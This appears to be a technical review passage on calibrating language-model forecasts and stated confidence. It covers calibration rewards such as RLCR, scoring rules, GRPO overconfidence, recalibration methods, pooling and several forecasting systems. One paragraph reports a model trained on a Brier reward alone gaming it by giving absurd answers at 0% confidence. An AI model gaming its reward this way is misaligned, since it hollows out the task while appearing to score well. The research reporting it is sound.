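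Stated confidence can behave differently from token probabilities, because a reward for correct answers doesn't score it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had to answer without enough evidence. They rewarded one copy only for correct answers and trained another with their own reward, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which also scores the stated confidence. They tested all versions on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions.

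| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Rewarded for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

According to the paper's summary, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but on HotpotQA the ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, the base model's confidence averaged about 93% on both kinds of question, and the reward for correct answers raised it to about 100%. The ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose more than confidence did, and it rose on the other questions because accuracy barely changed. The AUC of the confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50, so confidence no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

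These base-model figures also show that good calibration in sampled answers does not extend to stated confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues counted direct answers and found Qwen's base models, among others, well calibrated, but this one's stated confidence was 93% even though most of its HotpotQA answers were wrong.

### Rewarding an accurate probability

A proper scoring rule removes the reward for exaggerated forecasts. If an event has a 70% chance and the reward is the negative Brier score, the algebra given earlier shows that a forecast of $r$ receives an average reward of $-(r-0.7)^2-0.21$, which is highest at $r=0.7$. The reward depends on the number the model writes, so the model can write "70%" every time without forecasting that the event is certain.

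The same fix works for token-derived probabilities. *SanSi* (2026) subtracts the probability of the sampled answer from the usual reward of 1 or 0. If "Yes" is right 70% of the time but the model gives it a probability of 90%, its average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, and the average reward for "No" is 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2. Training then moves probability from "Yes" to "No" until "Yes" reaches 70%, where both average rewards are zero. On average, the updates are the same as when minimizing a Brier score. In three repetitions, the resulting models had ECEs of 0.064 to 0.093, slightly better than the 0.079 to 0.100 from ordinary supervised training.

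Factual questions create a further difficulty because the model chooses both the answer and the confidence it assigns to it. If the Brier score is the whole reward, the model can get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer 0% confidence. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) shows this happening. After training on mathematics problems with a Brier reward alone, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had an ECE of 0.006 and got 0.13% of the answers right.

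RLCR avoids this by adding a point for a correct answer. With $c=1$ for a correct answer, $c=0$ for a wrong one, and a stated confidence $q$, the reward is

$$c-(q-c)^2 .$$

If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the average reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$. The model does best by choosing the answer with the largest $p$ and stating $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. Some proper scoring rules, such as the log score, can't replace the Brier score here. With the log score, an honest 50% guess would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0.

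On HotpotQA, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and its accuracy was about one percentage point lower. In a second experiment, on mathematics, RLCR reduced the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy. The RLCR models also wrote an analysis of their uncertainty before giving a probability, but this explains only a small part of the gain. On HotpotQA, adding such an analysis to the model rewarded only for correct answers lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, while removing it from RLCR raised the ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

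### Training on real events

For a yes/no forecast, the model cannot choose an easier event, so the Brier score or log score can serve as the entire reward. Researchers use questions that resolved after the model's training data ends. The model reads news from before the outcome, writes a forecast, and receives a score based on what happened.

An earlier approach used outcomes to choose training examples. Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), generated many forecasts with reasoning, kept those that scored better than the human crowd, and fine-tuned GPT-4 to imitate them. Their models still rarely gave probabilities below 5%, even when the evidence supported such low values. Reinforcement learning instead scores the forecasts the model makes as it trains, including the bad ones.

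*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. The model was trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 computer-generated ones in chronological order. Each question was used only once, because on a second pass the model would already have learned the outcome. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) used the log score to train Qwen3-32B on 5,120 questions generated from news articles. The table also includes the log-score version of GPT-OSS-120B from the earlier comparison of five scoring rules. The table's last column gives the approximate ECE of a perfect forecaster whose forecasts are spread evenly over ten groups.

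| Trained model | Test questions | ECE, before → after | Brier score, before → after | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 1,265 from Polymarket | 0.089 → 0.054 | 0.215 → 0.192 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 293 from Metaculus | 0.218 → 0.104 | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3-32B | 500 from news | 0.173 → 0.060 | 0.243 → 0.198 | 0.04 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 965 from news | 0.110 → 0.043 | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.03 |

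Calibration improved in every test, and much of the remaining error could be due to chance. All three models had already been through post-training, so the results show that further training can reduce miscalibration, but not how the retrained models compare with the original base models. All three studies come from Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the tools for generating the questions.

Better calibration was a large part of the gain in accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, an ECE of 0.110 implies a calibration loss of at least 0.110², or 0.012, compared with a total improvement in the Brier score of 0.021. Discrimination improved less, with the AUC rising from 0.725 to 0.741. The 14-billion-parameter model was still much less accurate than Polymarket's prices, which had a Brier score of 0.151 on the same questions.

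The choice of scoring rule also mattered, although the same forecast is best under every proper rule. Turtel and colleagues tested one rule, Beta(8,8), that mainly penalizes errors near 50%. Training with it lowered GPT-OSS-120B's ECE only from 0.110 to 0.095. Correcting a forecast from 5% to 15% barely improves the score under this rule, so limited training may never make the correction. The log score penalizes such errors heavily, which can make training unstable. The forecasting company Mantic reports more stable training with the Brier score in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (Thinking Machines, 2026). Its training raised GPT-OSS-120B's Metaculus baseline score from 38.6 to 45.8, which corresponds to typically giving 69% rather than 65% to what actually happened. Mantic does not report calibration.

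A model's ECE can improve without its forecasts becoming useful. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen3.5 model search the web during training and rewarded it according to its Brier score. Its ECE on 265 Polymarket questions fell from 0.185 to 0.128. The paper presents the trained model's Brier score of 0.254 as beating Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but always answering 50% would have scored slightly better, at 0.25. The market, whose prices the models could not see, scored about 0.19. The researchers deliberately made the questions hard by keeping only those with a market price between 10% and 90%. The two ECEs also cover different sets of questions, because the untrained model forecast only 79% of them and the trained one nearly all.

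### The trouble with a single outcome

Each real event resolves only once, so the reward is noisy. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a model gives it 70% in one run and 90% in another. If the event happens, the 90% forecast scores better by 0.08. If it doesn't, the 70% forecast scores better by 0.32. The more extreme forecast therefore scores better 70% of the time, but the accurate one is ahead by 0.04 on average because its margin is larger when the event doesn't happen.

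A common training method, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), removes this advantage. It samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. With two answers, the better forecast gets +1 and the worse one gets −1, however small the difference between their rewards. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a 90% forecast beats the honest 70% forecast whenever the event happens, so it averages 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4 and the honest forecast averages −0.4. The same calculation favours 99% over 90%, so training pushes forecasts towards certainty even though the Brier score is proper.

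This fits what happened to the 14-billion-parameter model. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were in the 0–10% or 90–100% ranges, and many were exactly 0 or 1. It forecast a probability of exactly 0 that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference, after reasoning that the probability was "extremely low, almost zero". When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share in those ranges fell to 7.9%. Some output then mixed Chinese with English or became gibberish, so they added penalties for such text.

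Training can also replace the single outcome with a less noisy target. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested the effect of noise with arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward depended on how close the model came to the answer. In another, the target was either 100 or 0, drawn at random with the answer as the percentage chance of 100. Of two runs of the noisy version, one learned nearly as well as with the exact answers, and the other did little better than a model rewarded only for correct formatting.

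Levy then trained a small Qwen model to predict Polymarket prices for real events, and it came closer to those prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. Prices are an easier target to learn, but training on them teaches the model to imitate traders, including their mistakes. Testing the forecasts against market prices also can't show whether they match what happens.

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to forecast which team would win an American football game already in progress. They rewarded it for matching how often teams in similar positions had won in past games, and it became as well calibrated as the betting market. Rewarding it based on the outcomes of individual games failed in their experiments and damaged its reasoning, so they also prevented the reward from changing the reasoning text.

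They conclude that such rewards degrade calibration in practice, but the improvements in the table above show that this conclusion is too general. Still, the failures show that a proper scoring rule alone is not enough. The frequency target also requires many comparable past cases, which are available for football but not for most political questions.

### Sharpness across questions and spread across runs

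The share of forecasts near 0% and 100%, taken across many questions, measures sharpness. It doesn't measure how much a model's forecasts vary across runs on a single question. A model could give 5% to one event and 95% to another and repeat both numbers in all ten runs, which would give it high sharpness and no spread across runs. Another model could average 50% on every event, with runs ranging from 30% to 70%, and so have low sharpness and a wide spread.

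A proper reward can correct the sharpness, but it still tends to shrink the spread across runs. Suppose a model's stated probabilities for an event average 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, while the best forecast from the available evidence is 70%. Under a Brier reward with a penalty $\beta$ for leaving the original model, the formula above multiplies the original distribution of stated numbers by $e^{-(r-0.7)^2/\beta}$. If the original distribution is roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, the new one is also roughly normal, with a standard deviation $s'$ given by

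$$\frac{1}{s'^2}=\frac{1}{s^2}+\frac{2}{\beta}.$$

With $\beta=0.005$, the average moves to 68% and the standard deviation falls to 4.5 points. With no penalty, the best policy is to write 70% in every run. Turtel and colleagues left out the penalty for a related reason, since the penalty makes the model give up accuracy to stay close to its starting point.

The forecast in this example has improved, so the smaller spread is not a fault. But the new standard deviation depends only on the old one and the strength of the penalty, so it would be the same for a well-understood event with a 70% chance as for an event about which the available news is useless. If each run finds different articles, the best forecast may differ between runs, and a Brier reward would preserve the spread that comes from those differences.

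For factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues provide fairly direct evidence that post-training makes runs agree too much, because they measure confidence as the share of runs that agree. For forecasts, published comparisons of the standard deviation across runs before and after fine-tuning are hard to find. In a similar measurement, Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model analyse the same answer several times and found that its stated confidence usually varied little. They measured this only after training, so the result can't show whether training reduced the variation.

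The comparison of five scoring rules comes closer. It sampled five forecasts per question from the untrained model and each trained version, then used a statistical model to divide differences in the Brier score into bias, information and noise (variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome). Versions with similar accuracy had different mixtures of the three. The noise estimate covers the whole question set, so it can't replace the standard deviation across runs on each question.

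Training also improved the forecasts in *Future-as-Label* by more than reduced scatter can explain. Taking the median of seven runs from the untrained Qwen3-32B improved its Brier score on Metaculus questions from 0.247 to 0.239 but worsened its ECE from 0.218 to 0.229. A single run of the trained model had a Brier score of 0.179. Most of the error must have been common to the runs, and training on outcomes corrected some of it.

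### Does calibration carry over?

Calibration learned on one kind of question carries over in part to others. The RLCR model trained on HotpotQA had an ECE of 0.03 on HotpotQA and 0.21 on the six other question sets, compared with 0.40 for the base model. The RLCR model trained on mathematics had an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 on other questions. Training on examples before RLCR lowered the 0.25 to 0.18, but accuracy on those other questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. In each case the model was better calibrated on unfamiliar questions than before training, but still far too confident.

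Qwen3-32B's calibration seems to worsen less from one kind of forecasting question to another. The model was trained on computer-generated questions based on news articles. Its ECE was 0.060 on new questions of that type and 0.104 on questions written by people on Metaculus, though some of this difference is due to the smaller number of Metaculus questions.

In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested whether training on forecasts also helps with factual questions. They generated about 52,000 forecasting questions from news articles, such as who would become Ukraine's next prime minister. Their model, OpenForecaster8B, had to give an answer and the probability that it was right. At first, over 40% of the questions selected from the articles contained the answer. Training on these questions made the model worse at forecasting, so the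 researchers rewrote or removed them.

On open-ended questions, the RLCR reward gives a model little incentive to guess when it is unlikely to be right. An answer with a 5% chance of being right, stated with 5% confidence, earns an average of 0.05², or 0.0025, barely more than the zero for giving up. After training with that reward, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence in about 40% of cases. Chandak and colleagues added another point for a correct answer, which raises the average for the 5% guess to 0.0525 without changing the best probability to state. The share of "Unknown" answers then fell to about 4%, and accuracy improved.

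The finished model was better calibrated on three sets of questions it had not trained on: SimpleQA, which has obscure factual questions, and GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, which have exam questions. But training on open-ended questions alone did not improve yes/no forecasts on Metaculus, so the final training mixture included 2,000 yes/no questions.

Training also affected coherence unevenly. *OpenForecaster*, a post about the same project, reports that violations of the rule for two events both happening fell by 75% on the betting-profit measure described earlier, while violations of the rule for opposites rose by 46%. The post reports an overall reduction of 15% on this measure, but the paper reports 44%. A model can therefore become better calibrated on average and still give more contradictory answers about an event and its opposite.

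*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) points out that no one has tested whether this training carries over to betting real money or to tournaments against experts. Forecasts of rare events and of events far in the future are also largely untested, because the training questions mostly resolve within weeks or months. A fine-tuned model still needs a separate calibration test on the kind of question it will be asked. Retraining may not be the best way to fix miscalibration, since Dai and colleagues report that a small calibrator added to an unchanged model generally outperformed models fine-tuned for forecasting.

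## Correcting and combining forecasts

Someone who can't retrain a model can still adjust its forecasts. Recalibration passes each forecast through a function fitted to earlier forecasts and outcomes. Pooling merges several forecasts of the same event into one. Simple recalibration uses no knowledge of the individual event, but pooling can combine information from different runs or models.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

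*Platt scaling* uses the same logistic regression as the earlier calibration test, but takes its output as the corrected forecast. It multiplies the log-odds of each forecast by a slope and adds an intercept, both chosen to minimize log loss on past questions. If the intercept is zero, a slope below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50% and a slope above 1 pushes them away from it. For example, a slope of 0.6 reduces the log-odds of a 90% forecast from 2.20 to 1.32, which corresponds to 79%.

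| Original forecast | Slope 0.6 | Slope 1.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 56% | 67% |
| 70% | 62% | 81% |
| 80% | 70% | 92% |
| 90% | 79% | 98% |
| 99% | 94% | 99.97% |

The intercept moves all forecasts in the same direction. With a slope of 1, an intercept of −0.5 turns 50% into 38%. *Temperature scaling* leaves out the intercept, so it never moves a forecast across 50%.

Some papers use the name "Platt scaling" for a different function. Dai and colleagues apply the logistic curve to the probability itself instead of its log-odds. With this version, no choice of slope and intercept leaves every forecast unchanged, so the method may distort forecasts that were already calibrated. This may be why it raised the ECE from 0.046 to 0.061 for the Qwen3-32B model trained on news questions.

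*Isotonic regression* finds the best-fitting function that never decreases, without assuming a particular curve. Suppose a model has given 20 forecasts each of 60%, 70% and 80%, and 11, 15 and 13 of the events happened. The frequencies are 55%, 75% and 65%. Because the last two are in the wrong order, isotonic regression merges those groups and gives both 28/40, or 70%. The method is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more data. If the lowest few forecasts in the fitting data all resolved "No", it maps them to exactly 0%, and the log penalty is infinite if a later forecast mapped to 0% resolves "Yes".

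Neither Platt scaling nor isotonic regression improves discrimination, because the AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts. Platt scaling with a positive slope keeps that order, and isotonic regression at most turns neighbouring forecasts into ties, so neither can reverse the order when a model gives a higher probability to an event that fails than to one that happens. For Claude Sonnet 4, Dai and colleagues found that Platt scaling lowered the ECE from 0.104 to 0.034 and the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129, while the AUC stayed at 0.723. With isotonic regression, the AUC was 0.724.

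### Three ways to pool

The simplest ways to pool forecasts are to average the probabilities, take their median, or average their log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that averaging log-odds, also called logarithmic pooling, typically gives a sharper forecast and is sensitive to probabilities near zero.

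| Forecasts | Average | Median | Average log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ten inflation forecasts from the introduction | 31% | 30% | 30.7% |
| 2%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 60% | 16% | 5% | 8.6% |
| 0.1%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 4.9% |

When forecasts are similar, the choice of method makes little difference. The average is the most sensitive to the 60% outlier, but replacing 2% with 0.1% nearly halves the result from averaging log-odds. A single forecast of exactly zero would reduce that result to zero.

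Averaging always improves on the typical squared error of the forecasts that go into it. For $K$ forecasts $p_k$ with average $\bar p$ and an outcome $y$,

$$\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-y)^2=(\bar p-y)^2+\frac1K\sum_k(p_k-\bar p)^2 .$$

The expected Brier score of a randomly chosen run equals the Brier score of the averaged forecast plus the variance across runs, so averaging improves the score by that variance. For the AIA Forecaster, averaging ten runs improved the Brier score by 0.0042, which implies a typical standard deviation across runs of about 6.5 percentage points.

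Alur and colleagues found almost no difference between pooling rules in that system. The average scored 0.1140, the median 0.1138, and the average without the highest and lowest runs 0.1142. The median helps more when a crowd's forecasts are erratic. In a public survey with about 49 answers per question, the median scored 0.145 and the average 0.159.

Unlike Platt scaling, averaging can improve discrimination. When Dai and colleagues averaged ten runs of Qwen3-32B, the AUC rose from 0.661 to 0.700 and the Brier score improved from 0.158 to 0.143. Platt scaling of a single forecast gave nearly the same Brier score, 0.142, by improving calibration alone. A forecaster can therefore gain from using both methods.

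Pooling also works across models. In 2024, Schoenegger and colleagues took the median forecast of twelve language models, which they called a "silicon crowd". *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that its accuracy was comparable to a human crowd's. Peng and colleagues tested whether two weaker models could beat a stronger one, using 70 forecasters from ForecastBench in 16 groups. In 11 groups, at least one weighted pair of weaker models matched or beat the strongest model, with weights learned from separate questions. Each group had about 70 such pairs, so some may have won by chance, and choosing a good pair in advance would be harder. Adding more models did not consistently help.

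### Why an average can be underconfident

Suppose an event has an even chance before anyone looks at the evidence, and two calibrated forecasters each say 80%. If both have read the same report, the right combined forecast is still 80%. If their evidence is independent, each piece multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined odds are 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging the probabilities, taking their median or averaging their log-odds gives 80% in both cases.

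Suppose, over many such events, each forecaster gives either 80% or 20% and is calibrated, and their evidence is independent. They agree 68% of the time. When both give 80%, the event happens 94% of the time, and when both give 20%, it happens 6% of the time, so their average is underconfident even though each forecaster is calibrated. When they disagree, their average is 50%, which is correct. The average has a Brier score of 0.131, better than either forecaster's 0.160, but changing 80% to 94% and 20% to 6% when they agree would improve it to 0.118.

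Ranjan and Gneiting demonstrated this problem for yes/no events in 2010. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the amount of underconfidence depends on how much the forecasts disagree. In this example, the average forecast would have a Brier score of 0.189 if events happened exactly as often as it implied. Its actual score is 0.131, and the difference of 0.058 is twice the typical variance between the two forecasts. Averaging lowers the actual error by that variance, and it raises the error implied by the forecast by the same amount because it moves the forecast towards 50%.

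The correction also has to allow for the chance of the event before anyone saw the evidence. If that chance is $\pi$ and the forecasters' evidence is independent given the outcome, the combined forecast $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\sum_k\log\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}-(K-1)\log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

*Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) warns that adding the forecasters' log-odds counts this starting chance more than once. Suppose the starting chance is 20% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 50%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 4, so the combined forecast should be 80%. Adding the log-odds gives 50%, and so does averaging them and multiplying the result by any slope, with no intercept.

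*Extremizing* means pushing a pooled forecast away from 50%. If the prior probability is 50%, the right slope by which to multiply the average log-odds is 1 when the forecasters share all their evidence, and $K$, the number of forecasters, when their evidence is independent. Ten runs of one model usually share much of their news and many of their errors, so their slope should be well below 10. A fitted slope also corrects for overconfidence or underconfidence in the individual runs, so it does not directly measure how much they share.

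Extremizing can make a forecast worse when the runs differ only because of sampling noise. If the best forecast is 80% and four runs return 72%, 76%, 84% and 88%, their average is already right, and extremizing it with a slope of 1.73 would move it to 92%. The same spread can therefore need different corrections, depending on whether the runs found different evidence.

Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy was the *beta-transformed linear pool*, which averages the probabilities and then passes the result through the cumulative curve of a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1 (*Combining Predictive Distributions*, 2011). The average stays the same if both of the curve's parameters equal 1, while an average of 80% becomes 94% if both equal 3. According to *Forecast combinations* (2022), unequal parameters allow asymmetric corrections, and the parameters can be fitted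 together with the forecasters' weights. Peng and colleagues' learned log-odds pooling also combines and corrects forecasts in one step, because its weights need not add up to 1.

### The AIA Forecaster

The AIA Forecaster, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, works in four steps:

1. Ten agents, all using OpenAI's o3 by default, search the news independently. Each chooses its next query based on what it has found, then gives a probability.
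2. The system averages the ten probabilities.
3. A supervising agent reads the agents' reasoning, identifies disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them. It then proposes a new forecast. The system uses this forecast only if the supervisor reports high confidence in the change, and otherwise keeps the average.
4. Platt scaling with a slope of $\sqrt3$, or 1.73, and no intercept moves the result away from 50%.

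Alur and colleagues tested these steps on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search, supervisor or Platt scaling | 0.1230 |
| One run with search | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten runs with search | 0.1140 |
| Average, revised by the supervisor | 0.1125 |
| Average, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |
| Complete system | 0.1076 |

Search made the largest difference, followed by Platt scaling. The supervisor improved the uncorrected average by 0.0015, but the complete system scored the same as the average with Platt scaling. The supervisor's gain depended on search. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the average, and one that had to choose the best of them scored 0.1191. Alur and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to outliers.

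The slope came from theoretical work by Neyman and Roughgarden, so it was not tuned to the test questions. Platt scaling scored 0.1071 when fitted to the other questions in the same benchmark, and a worse 0.1104 when fitted to an older question set. Isotonic regression scored 0.1097 and 0.1134 in the same two tests. Platt scaling therefore kept more than half of its benefit when fitted to the older questions, while isotonic regression kept hardly any.

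Alur and colleagues attribute the need for extremizing to post-training, which they think makes models hedge towards 50%. One of their examples is a 60% forecast that a bond index would rise within a month, which it did. But the model had found that the index rose in about 61% of past months, so the forecast looks reasonable. Pooling may also create the need for extremizing. The median superforecaster's forecasts also scored best when extremized, with a slope of 1.72, and post-training can't explain that result because the forecasters were human.

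The AIA Forecaster can also add information to a market price. On 1,610 forecasts for actively traded markets, it scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. An average of the two that gave the AIA Forecaster about a third of the weight scored 0.106. These forecasts cover only 322 markets at five dates each, so they are weaker evidence than forecasts for 1,610 separate markets would be. On 76 easier market questions, where the AIA Forecaster had seen the price, it scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 when averaged with the market.

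### The Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a system called BLF, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster. In each run, a model takes up to ten steps, such as searching the web or looking up a time series. After each step it updates a structured note with its current probability, the evidence on both sides and the open questions. For market questions it also sees the market price. The system then combines five runs as follows:

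1. It averages their log-odds.
2. It multiplies the average by a factor $\alpha=\max(f,\,1-cs)$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the log-odds across runs, and $f$ and $c$ are constants tuned on other questions. This *shrinkage* moves the forecast towards 50% when the runs disagree. With $c=0.2$, $s=1.5$ and a low enough $f$, the factor is 0.7 and 80% becomes 73%.
3. It applies Platt scaling with a shared slope and intercept, plus an extra offset for each question source. A penalty keeps the offsets small unless the data clearly support them.

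The offsets are needed because base rates differ too much between sources for a single intercept to suit them all. In the test set, none of the questions from one forecasting site resolved "Yes", compared with 80% to 95% of those from a database of economic and weather statistics.

Murphy tested the system on 400 ForecastBench questions from late 2025 and scored it with the Brier Index, $100(1-\sqrt{\text{Brier}})$, where higher is better. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the structured note raised the index by 3.0 points (95% interval 2.0 to 4.3). Most of the gain was on market questions, where the Brier score improved from about 0.045 to 0.025. Gemini 3 Flash gained 2.0 points, but GPT-5.4 did not improve. An earlier version of the paper reports that removing search lowered the index by 4.6 points.

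The statistical steps contributed less. Increasing the number of runs to five helped, and averaging log-odds was slightly better than averaging probabilities. The tuning set $\alpha$ to 1, which means no shrinkage. Platt scaling brought no clear overall gain for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in the earlier version's results, the offsets raised the index from 65.3 to 68.0 for a model without search that saw only market prices and base rates, whereas ordinary Platt scaling gave 65.1. These tests fitted the correction on all questions except the one it was applied to, so they don't show how well it would work on a later round.

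This differs from the AIA Forecaster, where Platt scaling accounted for most of the improvement after averaging. BLF used a newer model and averaged log-odds, which keeps forecasts further from 50%. Murphy also suggests that seeing market prices reduces the need for calibration. A slope of 1.73 is therefore not a safe default for every system. Using a supervisor isn't a safe default either, since a similar one did worse than simple averaging in Murphy's preliminary tests.

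One question does show what a good supervisor could add. Five runs estimated the chance that the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Their estimates averaged 57%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the answer was "No". One run found that the site used static map images, which take a long time to update, and estimated 28%. The other four missed this, but the average weighted all five runs equally.

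### A calibrator that reads the question

Dai and colleagues built a correction that can treat two forecasts of 30% differently. Their Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator is a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, with an added output layer. It reads a question and another model's stated probability, and returns a distribution over the event's chance. A Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$ has

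$$\text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{\alpha\beta}{(\alpha+\beta)^2(\alpha+\beta+1)} .$$

The distribution's mean serves as the corrected forecast, and its variance is meant to express epistemic uncertainty. For example, the two forecasters in the introduction both answered 60%, but Beta(30, 20) describes the one who was far more certain, and Beta(3, 2) describes the other. The calibrator returns a weighted mixture of five Beta distributions rather than just one, so it can represent a crowd split into two camps.

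The training loss has two parts. The first, the log loss, compares the mean with the outcome, so it is the same for Beta(30, 20) and Beta(3, 2), which both have a mean of 0.6. The second is the KL divergence between the histogram of human forecasts and the predicted distribution. For Metaculus questions, the histogram shows how much forecasters disagreed. Polymarket provides no individual forecasts, so Dai and colleagues used the prices over the life of the market. A price that jumps from 30% to 90% after an announcement produces a wide histogram even if traders largely agreed before and after it, so the variance reflects the arrival of news as well as disagreement.

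For Claude Sonnet 4, the calibrator improved the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.125, compared with 0.129 for Platt scaling. It also lowered the ECE to 0.027 and raised the AUC from 0.723 to 0.742. It can improve discrimination because it takes the question as input and can learn which kinds of events tend to happen. When trained on outcomes alone, it reached a Brier score of 0.128 and an AUC of 0.732, so the human forecasts accounted for part of the gain.

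A constant forecast of 17% scores 0.141 on this test set, which makes the weaker models' results less impressive. Platt scaling only brought Qwen3-32B to that score, and the calibrator reached 0.133. The calibrator scored 0.140 when given the question without an initial forecast.

### When the questions change

A correction fitted on one platform can make forecasts worse on another. Dai and colleagues applied corrections learned from Metaculus and Polymarket to 3,208 Kalshi questions. The results for Qwen3-32B were:

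| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | 0.097 | 0.238 | 0.651 |
| Platt scaling | 0.148 | 0.251 | 0.651 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.141 | 0.244 | 0.651 |
| Beta-Bernoulli Calibrator | 0.059 | 0.228 | 0.658 |

The difference in base rates is a likely cause. In Nel's set of Kalshi questions, 40% resolved "Yes", compared with 17% in Dai and colleagues' original test set, so a correction fitted to the lower rate would make forecasts on Nel's questions too low. Balancing a question set by outcome also distorts calibration by changing the base rate.

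The results in *CHAIN* fit this explanation. On four question sets unlike those used in the main test, Platt scaling raised GPT-4o-mini's average ECE from 0.177 to 0.338 and isotonic regression raised it to 0.337, while temperature scaling lowered it to 0.118. On KalshiBench, the Platt-scaled forecasts of both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were on the right side of 50% in 39.8% of cases, about the share of questions that resolve "Yes". This suggests that Platt scaling pushed nearly every forecast above 50%. Temperature scaling can't move a forecast across 50% because it has no intercept.

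It therefore makes sense to refit the intercept first for a new kind of question. This takes far fewer outcomes than refitting a whole curve, since 100 independent questions are enough to estimate the base rate with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Until those outcomes are available, a correction without an intercept is safer, although its slope may also be wrong for the new questions.

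The calibrator's success on Kalshi is encouraging, but Kalshi is only one new platform, and its questions were filtered by topic and trading volume in much the same way as the training data. If 40% of these questions also resolved "Yes", always forecasting 40% would score 0.240, so the calibrator's 0.228 would be only a modest improvement.

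## Separating sampling noise from disagreement

The right correction for an averaged forecast depends on whether the individual forecasts differ by chance or because they rest on different evidence. Their standard deviation alone can't distinguish the two cases. Distinguishing them requires repeating the forecasts while holding some things fixed and changing others.

### What can differ between two agents

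Two agents may forecast the same event differently for five reasons:

- the random draw of tokens, when everything else is the same
- the wording of the prompt
- the persona, such as an instruction to answer as a cautious economist
- the information retrieved
- the model

Only the random draw is pure sampling noise. The other four change what the agent knows or how it interprets the question.

Sampling noise and disagreement are harder to separate when agents search. In Murphy's "Gulf of America" example, only one of the five runs found information about the static maps. It did so by chance, but its forecast then used evidence the others lacked. To separate the two effects, a researcher can save the documents from several runs and have the model forecast repeatedly from each set. Differences among forecasts based on the same documents are sampling noise, and differences between the averages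 for different sets come mostly from search.

Different models can also agree because they share information. Murphy compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical forecasts and 1 bit for completely opposite ones. On ForecastBench, the divergence between pairs of models averaged 0.006 to 0.014 bits. Murphy attributes this low divergence to the models' identical prompts, tools and search results. When two forecasts are near 50%, a divergence of 0.01 bits means they differ by about 12 percentage points. On a set of Metaculus questions, the divergence was 0.028 to 0.052 bits, or a difference of about 20 to 27 points near 50%.

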